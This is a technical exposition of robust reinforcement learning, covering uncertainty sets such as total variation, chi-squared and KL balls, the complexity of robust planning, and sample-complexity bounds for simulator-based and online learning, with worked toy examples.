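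max over π of min over P of V(π, P) = min over P of max over π of V(π, P).

To see why, suppose we combine the solutions to all the minimizations in the robust Bellman equation into a single rule P\*. Under P\*, that equation becomes an ordinary Bellman equation with the same solution, so even a policy designed for P\* earns no more than the robust value. The robust policy and P\* are therefore best replies to each other, and P\* plays much the same role as the least favorable prior in the previous section. P\* need not be the worst rule for other policies, which may have different weaknesses.

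### Three kinds of ball

U(s, a) is usually a ball of radius σ around a nominal distribution p. Common ways to measure distance from p are total variation, χ² (chi-squared) divergence and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The two divergences are not strictly distances, because swapping the order of the two distributions being compared can change the result. Shi and colleagues chose total variation and χ² because both are easy to implement and practitioners already use them.

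Suppose a safe action is known to be worth exactly 0.6, while a risky action is worth 1 with nominal probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Without robustness, the agent takes the risky action. With a ball around the risky action's distribution, the agent judges that action by the lowest success probability in the ball, and switches to the safe action once that probability falls below 0.6.

| Ball | Distance of q from p | Risky action's worst case at σ = 0.1 | Radius at which the agent switches |
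|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|q(s) − p(s)\| | 0.700 | 0.2 |
| χ² | Σ (q(s) − p(s))²/p(s) | 0.674 | 0.25 |
| KL | Σ q(s) ln(q(s)/p(s)) | 0.605 | about 0.105 |

For total variation, nature moves probability σ from the best outcomes to the worst one, so the risky action is worth 0.8 − σ. With χ², it is worth 0.8 − 0.4√σ until it reaches zero. For KL, the radius at the switch is the distance from a success probability of 0.8 to one of 0.6:

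0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

The same radius can therefore produce quite different amounts of caution with different kinds of ball, so a radius chosen for one kind cannot be reused for another.

With many possible next states, the minimization over a KL ball looks hard, because nature has to choose a whole distribution. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use an equivalent problem, called the *dual*, with a single unknown λ. If v(s) now stands for the total value of outcome s, including any immediate reward, then

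min of E_q[v] over the KL ball = max over λ ≥ 0 of {−λ ln E_p[exp(−v/λ)] − λσ}.

The derivation replaces the limit on the distance with a penalty of λ per unit of distance. The worst-case q then minimizes E_q[v] + λ(KL(q, p) − σ), where KL(q, p) is the distance in the table. For a fixed λ, we get this q by multiplying each nominal probability p(s) by exp(−v(s)/λ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability toward bad outcomes. Substituting this q gives the expression in braces, and the right λ maximizes it. In the example with σ = 0.105, the maximum is at λ ≈ 1.02, which changes the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The planner only has to search over one number for each state and action, however many next states there are.

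The balls also differ in which outcomes they allow. A total variation ball can include outcomes that never occur in the nominal environment, like the fall down the stairs in the first section. KL and χ² balls cannot, because the ratio q(s)/p(s) is infinite when p(s) is zero and q(s) is not. Suppose the risky action could lead to such a fall, with a reward of −10. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the action's value drops to 0.25. With a KL radius of 0.05, its value is about 0.665, regardless of the reward for falling.

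Neither behavior is always preferable. A KL ball gives no protection against dangers that the simulator leaves out. A total variation ball does, but it can be too suspicious of actions that are well understood. Suppose the designer used the same total variation radius for the safe action, and nature could divert it to an outcome worth 0. The safe action would then be worth only 0.6(1 − σ), and the agent would keep taking the risky one until σ reached 0.5. A KL ball leaves an action with a certain outcome unchanged. (Outcomes missing from the nominal environment cause a further problem, covered later, for agents that have to explore.)

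Even a KL ball becomes extreme if its radius σ is large enough. Let p_min be the smallest positive probability in the nominal environment. Wang and colleagues prove that once σ reaches ln(1/p_min), planning reduces to a "worst-path" problem, where nature can make any nominally possible outcome certain. In the example, this happens at σ = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and the risky action is then worth nothing.

### What rectangularity gives away

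The independence that makes planning tractable also lets nature combine worst cases that could never occur together.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by crossing a lobby and then a courtyard, with only one attempt at each. A tour group spends the day in one of the two places. The robot crosses the occupied place with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.9, so it delivers the parcel with probability 0.45 wherever the group is. A rectangular set built from the same ranges also contains an environment where the group is in both places, which lowers the probability of delivery to 0.25. If a basement route succeeds with probability 0.4, a planner using the rectangular set chooses the basement, and the true worst-case probability of delivery is 0.4 instead of 0.45.

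Enlarging the set can only lower the computed guarantee, so the guarantee is still valid. However, the chosen policy can be worse, and this loss can grow with the number of uncertain quantities. If ten transition probabilities are estimated independently, and each estimate has a 5% chance of being too high by more than some margin, the chance that all ten are too high by that much is about one in ten trillion. A rectangular set with those margins still includes this case.

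*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives two realistic sources of coupling. Statistical estimation often produces a joint confidence region, which limits the total error across all transition probabilities, so a large error in one leaves less room for error in the others. In healthcare, shared factors such as a patient's genetic background may affect many transitions at once.

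Grand-Clément proves that the solution of the robust Bellman equation is the best guarantee for every reward function, discount factor and starting distribution only if the convex hull of U (the set together with all its mixtures) is rectangular. The equation may still work for a non-rectangular set with one particular reward function.

One compromise is to let nature choose a few shared factors independently. Each next-state distribution is a mixture of these factors with known weights, so changing one factor affects many states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives an efficient algorithm for such sets. In its experiments, the resulting policy had better worst-case and nominal rewards than a policy computed for a rectangular set. This suggests that some of the reward that seems to be lost to robustness is lost because of the shape of the set. But the designer has to know the weights,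 and the factors have to describe the real dependence between states reasonably well.

### When planning becomes intractable

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that robust planning is NP-hard for general sets U, even convex ones, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that robust planning can be solved in polynomial time if U is both convex and rectangular.

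The problem can be hard even if the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that starts with n cities connected by one-way roads. The agent begins in the first city and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road out of each city, but the probabilities on the roads into each city must also add up to 1. The set is convex, but it is not rectangular because nature's choices in one city limit its choices in the others.

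Nature lowers the agent's value by delaying its return to the first city. The condition on incoming roads implies that the average return time is at most n steps. Because of discounting, a random return time is better for the agent than a fixed one with the same average. The worst possible case is therefore a return after exactly n steps every time, which gives the agent a value of 1/(1−γ^n). Nature can achieve this only if a round trip exists that visits every city exactly once. Computing the worst-case value would thus determine whether such a trip exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem and is NP-hard.

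Some coupled sets are easier to handle. The hard examples described in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) involve many linear constraints, while the paper itself studies sets with one overall limit on the deviations. Wang and Si report that researchers have found a polynomial-time method for evaluating policies on one family of coupled sets, those that limit the sum of the absolute deviations.

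### When randomness and memory help

For an sa-rectangular set, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal, even if the sets U(s, a) are not convex. This is because nature's best choice for each action in the Bellman equation doesn't depend on how often the agent takes that action.

In an intermediate class, the *s-rectangular* sets, nature's choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other, but its choices in different states are independent. The two routes from the depot are an example, because one of them is locked and so the probability that the first is open determines the probability that the second is. The coin toss therefore still guarantees 0.5 with an s-rectangular set, but not with an sa-rectangular one.

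The Bellman equation for s-rectangular sets therefore maximizes over probabilities x(a) of taking each action:

v(s) = max over x of min over P_s in U(s) of Σ x(a)·P_s(s′|a)·[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)], summed over all a and s′,

where P_s is nature's joint choice for all the actions in s. If U is convex, value iteration still works and memory is still unnecessary, but each update now requires solving a small game instead of comparing a list of numbers. Grand-Clément shows that the agent never has to randomize over more than d + 1 actions in a state, where d is the dimension of U(s). With the two routes d is 1, so two actions are enough. Exact solutions can be awkward even in tiny problems. In one of his examples, with two states, two actions and γ = 1/2, the agent has to take the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.732.

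Memory becomes useful if an s-rectangular set is not convex. In another of his examples, one of two actions always earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It chooses at every second step and receives any reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory is to pick either action with equal probability each time, which guarantees an expected discounted return of 2.37. If the agent instead picks at random once, remembers whether it was rewarded and then always takes the good action, the guarantee rises to 4.29.

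Now suppose the set also contains all mixtures of the two rules, including the one where each action succeeds half the time. Nature can choose that rule, under which there is nothing to learn, and the best guarantee falls back to 2.37. Adding mixtures is harmless in a single round, as noted earlier, but it can be costly when nature has to commit to one rule and the agent has time to identify it. (Whether nature really has to commit is the subject of a later section.)

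In general non-rectangular sets, the agent may need both randomness and memory, and the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. Grand-Clément gives an example where the same unknown probability affects two states in opposite ways. If the agent is certain to start in the second state, it should always take the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take that action in the second state only half the time, because the worst-case probability now depends on both states. No single policy is best for both starting distributions, so a planner choosing an action in one state has to consider how the agent might have reached it.

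## How many samples does robustness cost with a simulator?

The planning methods in the previous section need an exact description of the nominal environment, but a learner with simulator access has only random draws from it. The learner must draw enough samples to find a policy within ε of the best worst-case value. Depending on the uncertainty set, robustness can raise the number of samples needed a hundredfold or lower it tenfold, even though the policy has to work in environments that the learner never samples.

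### The plug-in method

The usual approach is to estimate the nominal environment and then plan as if the estimate were correct:

1. Draw N next states from the simulator for each state and action, which takes NSA draws in total.
2. Estimate each transition probability by the fraction of draws that produced that next state.
3. Put a ball of radius σ around each estimated distribution.
4. Run robust value iteration on these balls and return the resulting policy.

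Without step 3, this is a standard method for ordinary MDPs. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this type attain the best possible sample complexity for ordinary reinforcement learning, even when data are very scarce, but use more memory and computation. Standard versions of Q-learning, which learns values directly without estimating the environment, need more samples than this optimum in some regimes.

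This works with scarce data because an ordinary planner uses the estimated distribution only to average the values of the next states, and estimating one average takes far fewer draws than estimating a whole distribution. N can therefore be much smaller than S, even though most of the estimated probabilities are then zero.

### Where the standard rate comes from

The sample complexity of an ordinary MDP is SA/((1−γ)³ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms, as we do throughout this section. To see where the cube comes from, let G be the gap between the values of the best and worst states. If rewards are between 0 and 1, G is at most 1/(1−γ).

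The average of N next-state values can be wrong by about G/√N. This error recurs at every step of the effective horizon, which is about 1/(1−γ) steps long, so the total error is about G/((1−γ)√N). Setting the total equal to ε, with G at its maximum of 1/(1−γ), gives a crude estimate of N = 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²), or 10⁸/ε² for γ = 0.99.

The true figure is a hundred times smaller, because values cannot fluctuate by the full gap at every step. The expected value of the next state differs from the current value by no more than about 1. Once luck has carried the agent from one end of the range to the other, it therefore needs about G steps on average to get back. Changes of size G happen only about once in G steps, and the average variance per step is of order G²/G = G instead of G². The total error is then about √(G/N)/(1−γ), which gives

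N ≈ G/((1−γ)²ε²).

With G = 1/(1−γ), this is the standard rate. The formula also shows that robustness could reduce the number of draws the learner needs, if the worst case makes the states more alike and so shrinks G.

### Why total variation saves samples

Before Shi and colleagues published their preprint in 2023, it was unclear whether robustness made any difference to the number of samples. For total variation balls, they proved matching upper and lower bounds of

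SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × min{1/(1−γ), 1/σ}.

This number of samples is never more than the standard rate. The two are equal while σ is below 1−γ, and above that the number of samples falls in proportion to 1/σ.

The saving comes from the gap G. A total variation ball lets nature move probability σ from any state and action to the worst state, even if the nominal environment never leads there. Let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest robust values. The agent earns at most 1 now, and with probability σ it then lands in the worst state, so

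v_max ≤ 1 + γ[(1−σ)v_max + σv_min].

Rearranging gives a gap of at most 1/(1−γ+γσ). For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this is about 9.2, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem. A good position is worth less if nature can move the agent out of it at any step, so errors about how to reach it matter less.

There is one complication. The argument about fluctuations limits the variance under nature's worst-case rule, but the draws come from the nominal environment. In their proofs, Shi and colleagues show that moving probability σ changes the variance by at most about 2σG². Since G is at most about 1/σ here, the change is at most about 2G, which leaves the rate as it was. (This step fails for some other uncertainty sets, with consequences described at the end of this section.)

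To show that no method can do better, Shi and colleagues use a problem that has essentially two states. The agent earns nothing in the start state. One action takes it to a rewarding state with probability p, and another does so with the slightly lower probability p − Δ, but the learner doesn't know which is which. In the rewarding state, the agent earns 1 per step and, in the nominal environment, stays forever. Nature can lower the chance of reaching the rewarding state by σ and can send the agent back to the start state with probability σ at each step.

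Let m be the larger of σ and 1−γ, and let p be slightly above m. Telling the two actions apart takes about m/Δ² draws. The rewarding state is worth about 1/m more than the start state, so the wrong action loses about Δ/m per step, or Δ/((1−γ)m) over the effective horizon. If this loss equals ε, then Δ = ε(1−γ)m, and the learner needs about 1/((1−γ)²mε²) draws. A learner that samples every state-action pair equally often needs SA times as many, which matches the rate above.

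Part of the saving depends on how we measure accuracy. In the example with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, suppose the allowed error is 1% of the largest possible gap in value between states, instead of a fixed ε. The allowed error is then 1 in the ordinary problem, which needs 10⁶ SA draws, but only about 0.1 in the robust problem, which needs 10⁷ SA. So robustness saves samples if the designer cares about the absolute size of the error, but not if the designer cares about its size relative to the gap.

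### Why χ² costs more

The version that Shi and colleagues published in *Operations Research* draws opposite conclusions for the two kinds of ball: total variation needs fewer samples than the standard problem, while χ² needs far more. As Wang and colleagues summarize the χ² bounds, the standard rate is multiplied by

- 1 + max{σ, √σ}/(1−γ) in the upper bound, and
- 1 + σ/(1−γ) in the lower bound.

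The two agree for σ ≥ 1. For γ = 0.99, the comparison looks like this:

| Problem | Leading term | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁶ SA/ε² |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | SA/((1−γ)²σε²) | 10⁵ SA/ε² |
| χ², σ = 1 | σSA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10⁸ SA/ε² |

With 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 1, these come to 10 billion, 1 billion and 1 trillion draws. These figures leave out constants, which can be huge, so they are useful only for comparing the problems. The total variation proof has a constant of 1,508 in its error bound, which multiplies the number of draws by about 2.3 million. That constant is a by-product of the proof and a poor guide to how many draws the method needs in practice.

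The radii in the table are not equivalent, so the larger χ² ball could account for part of the difference. But χ² still requires more samples when its ball is smaller than the total variation ball. Every distribution within a χ² radius of 0.04 is also within a total variation distance of 0.1. At this χ² radius, the bounds are 5 × 10⁶ and 2.1 × 10⁷ SA/ε², at least 50 times the figure for total variation.

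To see why, consider a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good, which happens with a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step. Suppose the learner estimates this as 2 in 10,000. With γ = 0.99, the error has the following effects:

| Problem | Worst-case breakdown probability: true, estimated | Value: true, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | 0.0001, 0.0002 | 99.0, 98.1 |
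| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 0.1001, 0.1002 | 9.17, 9.16 |
| χ², σ = 1 | 0.0101, 0.0143 | 50.0, 41.3 |

With total variation, nature adds 0.1 to the probability whatever its nominal value, so the error almost disappears. With χ², nature raises a nominal probability p to p + √(σp(1−p)). For small p the square root is very steep, so a tiny error in p becomes a substantial error in the worst case.

This also explains the fourth power of the effective horizon. An estimate of a small p from N draws is typically off by √(p/N). The square root turns this into an error of about ½√(σ/N) in the worst-case probability, no matter how small p is. If that worst-case probability is around 1−γ, each unit of error in it changes the value by about 1/(1−γ)². The error in the value is therefore of order √(σ/N)/(1−γ)², and reducing it to ε takes about σ/((1−γ)⁴ε²) draws.

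Wang and colleagues list matching bounds for balls in general L_p distances, with the same rate as for total variation, which is itself an L_p distance up to a scale factor. For s-rectangular sets based on divergences, where the worst-case transition probabilities for different actions in a state can depend on each other, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives a rate of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²), or 10⁸ SA/ε² in our example.

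### KL balls and rare outcomes

For KL balls, early upper bounds contained the factor e^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Later work removed this factor, but the best bounds still exceeded the standard rate even for very small σ, although the robust problem becomes the ordinary one as σ approaches zero. Wang and colleagues removed this excess and gave the first lower bounds that together cover every radius.

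Their bounds depend on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment. For σ up to 1, the upper bound is the standard rate multiplied by

min{exp(2σ/p_min), 1 + 2√σ/p_min, 2/p_min} + √σ/(1−γ).

For σ from 1 to ln(1/p_min), the multiplier is 1/p_min + e^σ/(1−γ). The lower bound multiplies the standard rate by

max{1, σe^σ/(1−γ), σ²(1−γ)/p_min}

for σ from 1−γ to ln(1/p_min), and equals the standard rate below that. The next table gives the lower and upper bounds for γ = 0.99, in units of SA/ε² except in the last row.

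| Radius | p_min = 0.01 | p_min = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.0001 | 10⁶ (bounds match) | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ |
| σ = 0.01 | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 10⁶ to 10¹¹ |
| σ = 1 | 10⁸ (bounds match) | 10¹⁰ to 10¹² |
| σ ≥ ln(1/p_min) | 100 SA, for any ε | 10⁶ SA, for any ε |

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such dependence on p_min, because a one-in-a-million event barely affects an average and the learner can safely miss it. But with a KL ball of radius 1, nature can raise that event's probability to about 9.5%. With 100,000 draws, the learner has a 90% chance of never seeing the event. Its estimated probability is then zero, and every distribution in the KL ball around the estimate also gives it probability zero. If the learner sees the event once, the estimate is ten times too high, but this error matters much less because it raises the worst-case probability only from 9.5% to about 12%. With a χ² ball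 of radius 1, nature could raise one in a million only to about one in a thousand, so missing the event would matter less.

For larger radii, the factor e^σ has a similar explanation. Within a KL ball of radius σ, nature can raise an event's probability to 1 if its nominal probability is at least e^(−σ). The learner therefore has to know about events this rare, and an event with probability e^(−σ) appears only about once in e^σ draws.

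The bounds are tight for most radii when p_min is at least 1−γ, and the largest gap is a factor of 1/√(1−γ), or 10 for γ = 0.99. The gap can be much larger with rarer outcomes. For p_min = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 0.01, the number of samples needed could be anywhere from the standard rate to 100,000 times that rate. (Wang and colleagues state a smaller maximum gap in their introduction, which would be 10⁴ here, but their detailed tables give 10⁵.) A moderate amount of KL robustness may therefore still require almost no extra samples, even when some outcomes are very rare.

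The last row of the table is the worst-path regime from the previous section, where nature can make any nominally possible outcome certain. The number of draws falls sharply and no longer depends on ε, because the learner only has to find out which next states are possible, not how likely they are. If every possible next state has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance that 1,000 draws miss any particular one is at most about 4 in 100,000. Once the learner has seen them all, it can compute the best policy exactly, but that policy is extremely cautious because it treats every possible accident as certain.

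### Average reward and the two spans

All these bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they are of little use for an agent that runs indefinitely and values later rewards as much as early ones. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) study this case with total variation balls in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. The score is the long-run average reward per step in the worst environment, and ε is an error in that average. They assume that, for any fixed policy and allowed transition rule, the agent eventually settles into one set of states that doesn't depend on where it started.

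The effective horizon is now infinite, and a quantity called the *span* takes its place. If ρ is the best average reward, the robust Bellman equation becomes

ρ + h(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)h(s′)}.

Here h(s) measures the advantage of starting in state s. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest h, or 1 if that difference is smaller. Yang and colleagues write H₀ for the span in the nominal environment and H_σ for the span in the robust problem (neither is related to the episode length H). Ordinary average-reward learning takes about SAH₀/ε² draws.

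Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it is upright and nothing after a fall. In the nominal environment it never falls over, and if it starts on the ground, it gets up with a probability of 0.05 at each step. A fallen robot then loses 20 units of reward on average before it is upright, so H₀ = 20. Now let nature shift a probability of 0.02 in one or both states:

| Where nature can shift 0.02 | Span | Average reward |
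|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 20 | 1 |
| Only when the robot is on the ground | 33.3 | 1 |
| Only when it is upright | 14.3 | 0.71 |
| In both states | 20 | 0.6 |

The difference between the states grows if nature can only hinder recovery, but shrinks if nature can only knock the robot over, because the robot no longer stays upright. Neither span limits the other in general, since Yang and colleagues prove that for any fixed σ > 0, the two spans can take any pair of values of at least 1.

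They also prove that robustness lowers the best average reward by at most σH₀. At each step, nature can redirect a probability of at most σ, and each redirection reduces later reward by at most H₀. In the robot example, σH₀ is 0.4, which is exactly the loss in the last row of the table.

This bound tells the designer when robustness can be ignored. If σ = 0.001 and H₀ = 20, some policy that is optimal in the nominal environment is within 0.02 of the best worst-case average. A designer who needs no more accuracy than that can solve the ordinary problem. The number of samples needed depends on the same comparison:

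- SA·min{H₀, H_σ}/ε² if ε is well above σH₀, and
- SA·(min{H₀, H_σ} + σH_σ²)/ε² if ε is well below it.

These rates have matching lower bounds. Earlier upper bounds were proportional to the square of a span at least as large as H_σ, regardless of the radius.

The method is again plug-in, with a discount factor close enough to 1 that the discounted problem approximates the average-reward one. If the spans are known and robustness matters, this factor is γ = 1 − ε/(3H_σ). If they are unknown, the learner tries γ = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, computing one ordinary policy and one robust policy for each value. It then picks the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its worst-case average reward. This achieves the same rates without knowing either span. In simulations on small MDPs, Yang and colleagues measured how many draws per state and action gave a 95% chance of success. When they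 isolated the extra term, the number of draws grew in proportion to σ and to the square of H_σ, as the theory predicts.

### When the radius varies

The extra term σH_σ² and the finding that total variation saves samples come from analyses of different uncertainty sets, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Shi and colleagues use the same radius σ for every state and action, whereas Yang and colleagues let each state and action have its own radius, up to σ.

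When the radius is the same everywhere, nature can send the agent toward the worst state from any other state. By the earlier argument, the robust span is then at most 1/σ, so σH_σ² is no larger than H_σ. But if nature cannot change the transitions in most states, it cannot push the agent out of the good ones among them, and the span can stay large. The variance under the nominal environment can then exceed the variance under nature's rule by an amount of order σH_σ², and the learner has to average out this extra noise.

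Suppose H₀ = 100, the maximum radius is 0.1, and ε is small. The ordinary problem needs about 100 SA/ε² samples. If the radius is 0.1 everywhere, H_σ is at most 10, and the robust problem needs at most about (10 + 0.1 × 10²) SA/ε² = 20 SA/ε² samples, a fifth as many as the ordinary problem. If the radius can vary, H_σ can be 100, and the hardest robust problems need about (100 + 0.1 × 100²) SA/ε² = 1,100 SA/ε² samples, eleven times as many as the ordinary problem.

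A varying radius is often more natural, since a single radius would allow as much uncertainty in the parcel robot's well-understood corridor as in the lobby. Removing the unnecessary uncertainty about the corridor can only raise the guaranteed reward, but the learner may need more samples to find the policy that achieves it.

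## What changes when the agent must explore for itself?

Without simulator access, a learner can only learn about a state by reaching it. In this setting, the learner trains for T episodes in the nominal environment and chooses a policy before each one. Its performance is still measured by robust-value regret.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also requires exploration, but a bad decision in a state the agent rarely or never reaches hardly affects its average reward. Worst-case scoring may evaluate the agent in an environment where it reaches that state often. Lu and colleagues call this problem *support shift*, after the support of a distribution, which is the set of outcomes with positive probability.

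### A state that training never reaches

Lu and colleagues use a two-state example to show that support shift can make learning impossible. Each episode has three steps, and each step earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. During training, the agent starts in the good state and never leaves it. In the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability p, and the other with a lower probability q. The example has two versions, which differ only in which action is better. The test environment can have any transition rule within total variation distance σ of the training rule, where σ is at most q.

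Training looks the same in both versions because the agent spends all three steps in the good state and collects three rewards. But in the worst case, the agent slips into the bad state with probability σ after the first step, and planning the wrong action there lowers its expected reward for the episode by σ(p − q). Any plan for the bad state that is right in one version is wrong in the other, so in at least one version the expected regret is at least σ(p − q)T/2. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.02 per episode, however long training lasts. A longer version of the example gives a lower bound of order σHT.

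With simulator access, the same problem is easy. The learner starts in the bad state and tries each action a few dozen times.

Even when every state is possible in training, the learner may see too little of some states. Suppose the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2^(−H). For H = 30, that is about one chance in a billion at each step, so the learner still gets almost no data about the bad state. This variant also casts doubt on an early positive result. In 2022, Dong and coauthors assumed that any state could follow any other in training, and claimed regret of order √T for total variation balls. Lu and colleagues consider the claim invalid because the proof misuses a lemma. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports essential flaws in two lemmas of a 2024 version.

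### When the worst state is worth nothing

To make learning possible, Lu and colleagues assume *vanishing minimal value*, which means that even the best policy has a worst-case value of 0 from the worst state. The simplest way to satisfy this is with *fail-states*, which earn nothing and lead only to one another. If a fall down the stairs ends the parcel robot's trip without a reward, the bottom of the stairs is a fail-state. The assumption also covers some states that have an exit, if nature can close it, as it can when the exit's probability is at most σ.

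The dual form of the worst case over a total variation ball shows why this helps. If V(s) is the value of next state s and p is the nominal distribution, then

min of E_q[V] over the ball = max over η of {η − E_p[max(η − V, 0)] − σ·max(η − min V, 0)},

where η ranges from 0 to H. The learner can estimate the expectation under p from training data. The remaining unknown is min V, the value of the worst state anywhere, which training may never reveal. The assumption sets it to 0.

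In the game against nature, the worst case now amounts to ending the episode with probability σ at each step. If the episode continues, nature can choose the next state from any distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/(1−σ) times as likely as in training. (Lu and colleagues write 1 − σ/2 in place of 1 − σ, which does not fit their definition of total variation.) The 1 − σ probability of continuing cancels this increase, so the agent reaches each state outside the fail-states no more often than in training. If training reaches a state once in a million episodes, an agent that knows nothing about that state loses at most H in reward in one episode out of a million.

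A designer can always add an artificial fail-state. In an ordinary MDP, this changes nothing, because the agent never goes there. In a robust MDP, nature can send the agent there, so the guaranteed value may fall. With the numbers above, the maximin value in the two-state example drops from 2.79 to 2.71. The lower value is still a valid guarantee for the original problem, but the learner knows no more about what to do in the bad state.

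Lu and colleagues also describe an uncertainty set that avoids support shift. Rewards are discounted by γ per step, and the set allows no outcome to be more than 1/γ times as likely as in training. The probability of any path can then grow by a factor of at most 1/γ per step, which the discounting cancels. With this set, their algorithm works even if the original problem has no fail-states.

### Optimism about training, pessimism about deployment

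The algorithm, OPROVI-TV, repeats three steps in each episode:

1. Estimate the nominal transition probabilities from the transitions observed so far.
2. Working backward from the last step, compute an optimistic worst-case value Q̄(s, a) for each state and action.
3. Run one training episode, always taking the action with the highest Q̄, and add the new transitions to the data.

After the last episode, it returns one of the policies it played, chosen at random. The rule in step 2 is

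Q̄(s, a) = min{r(s, a) + min of E_q[V̄] over Û(s, a) + b(s, a), min{H, 1/σ}}.

Here Û(s, a) is the ball around the estimated distribution, V̄ is the optimistic value of the next state, and b(s, a) is a bonus for uncertainty. The main part of the bonus is proportional to √(Var/N), where Var is the estimated variance of the next state's value and N is the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s at this step. The cap of 1/σ comes from the limited gap between the best and worst states in a total variation ball, described in the previous section. The rule combines optimism about the unknown nominal environment with pessimism about how far the real one might deviate from it.

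If a policy's optimistic value is far above its true worst-case value, the bonuses along its path must be large. Playing the policy then produces data that shrink those bonuses, as long as training reaches the states that matter in the worst case. In the two-state example, the learner never visits the bad state, so the bonuses there never shrink.

With vanishing minimal value, the regret is at most of order

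√(min{H, 1/σ}·H²SAT),

ignoring logarithms. To get within a small ε of the maximin value, the learner needs about min{H, 1/σ}·H²SA/ε² episodes. For H = 100 and σ = 0.1, this is 10⁵ SA/ε², compared with 10⁶ SA/ε² for an ordinary MDP. The rate is the same as with simulator access if we treat H as the effective horizon. Once the worst state is worth nothing, having to explore does not worsen the rate.

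### Rare states in KL and χ² balls

KL and χ² balls cannot add outcomes that are impossible in training, but they can make rare ones common. He and colleagues measure this by the *supremal visitation ratio*,

C = sup q_h(s)/d_h(s) over all policies, steps h and states s,

where d_h(s) is the probability that the policy reaches s at step h in training, and q_h(s) is the same probability in the policy's worst case. Without robustness, C is 1. As we saw earlier, a KL ball of radius 1 can raise a probability of one in a million to about 9.5%, which makes C at least 95,000.

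They prove that regret of order √T is achievable for total variation, χ² and KL balls if C is bounded, although the KL result also needs a lower limit p_min on the positive transition probabilities. The leading terms of all three upper bounds contain √C, and a lower bound of order √(CT) shows that no algorithm can avoid this factor in general. The number of episodes needed therefore grows in proportion to C. In the hardest examples, C is 2^(2A), or about a million for ten actions. Replacing the ball with a penalty, which allows deviations of any size but penalizes them according to their distance, leads to the same dependence on C.

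In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) report bounds that do not contain C. For χ² balls, the regret is of order √(H⁴(1+σ)SAT), with a matching lower bound. They argue that rarely visited states are not a problem for χ² and KL balls.

A simple example suggests that they are. Suppose a robot tries 30 doors in turn, and in training each one is stuck half the time. Any open door leads to the office, where the robot earns 1. If all 30 are stuck, it ends up in a storeroom with two exits, only one of which leads to the office. Training reaches the storeroom about once in a billion trips. But with a χ² radius of 1, nature can raise the probability that a door is stuck from 0.5 to

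0.5 + √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.

Nature can therefore make every door stick, and the policy's worst-case value is 1 or 0 depending on which exit it would take. The learner can only guess the right exit until it has seen the storeroom. Each additional door doubles the expected wait but adds only one state and one step, so regret cannot be bounded by √T times a polynomial in S, A and H. We would expect this difficulty from the lower bound of He and colleagues, since C is about 2³⁰ in this example. The χ² upper bound thus seems to need a further condition, such as a limit on C.

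The KL bound does not conflict with the example, because it already contains an exponential factor:

√(H⁴·exp(2H²)·SAT/(p_min·σ²)).

For H = 10, exp(2H²) is about 10⁸⁷, so the bound has no practical use even though it grows only as √T. The conference version, *ORVIT*, also presents its results as free of additional assumptions, but the KL bound requires a positive p_min. The paper's lower bound for KL has p_min in the denominator in one place and 1 − p_min in another. Only the first version would show that rare outcomes necessarily make learning hard.

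### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with S, so they are of little use for problems with millions of states. One remedy is to assume that every next-state distribution is a mixture of d unknown distributions with known weights, like the shared factors in the section on planning. Nature then perturbs each of the d distributions separately.

Total variation suits this structure because its dual contains an expectation, which *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates by linear regression. The KL dual instead takes the logarithm of an estimated average, which can amplify errors by a factor of order exp(H).

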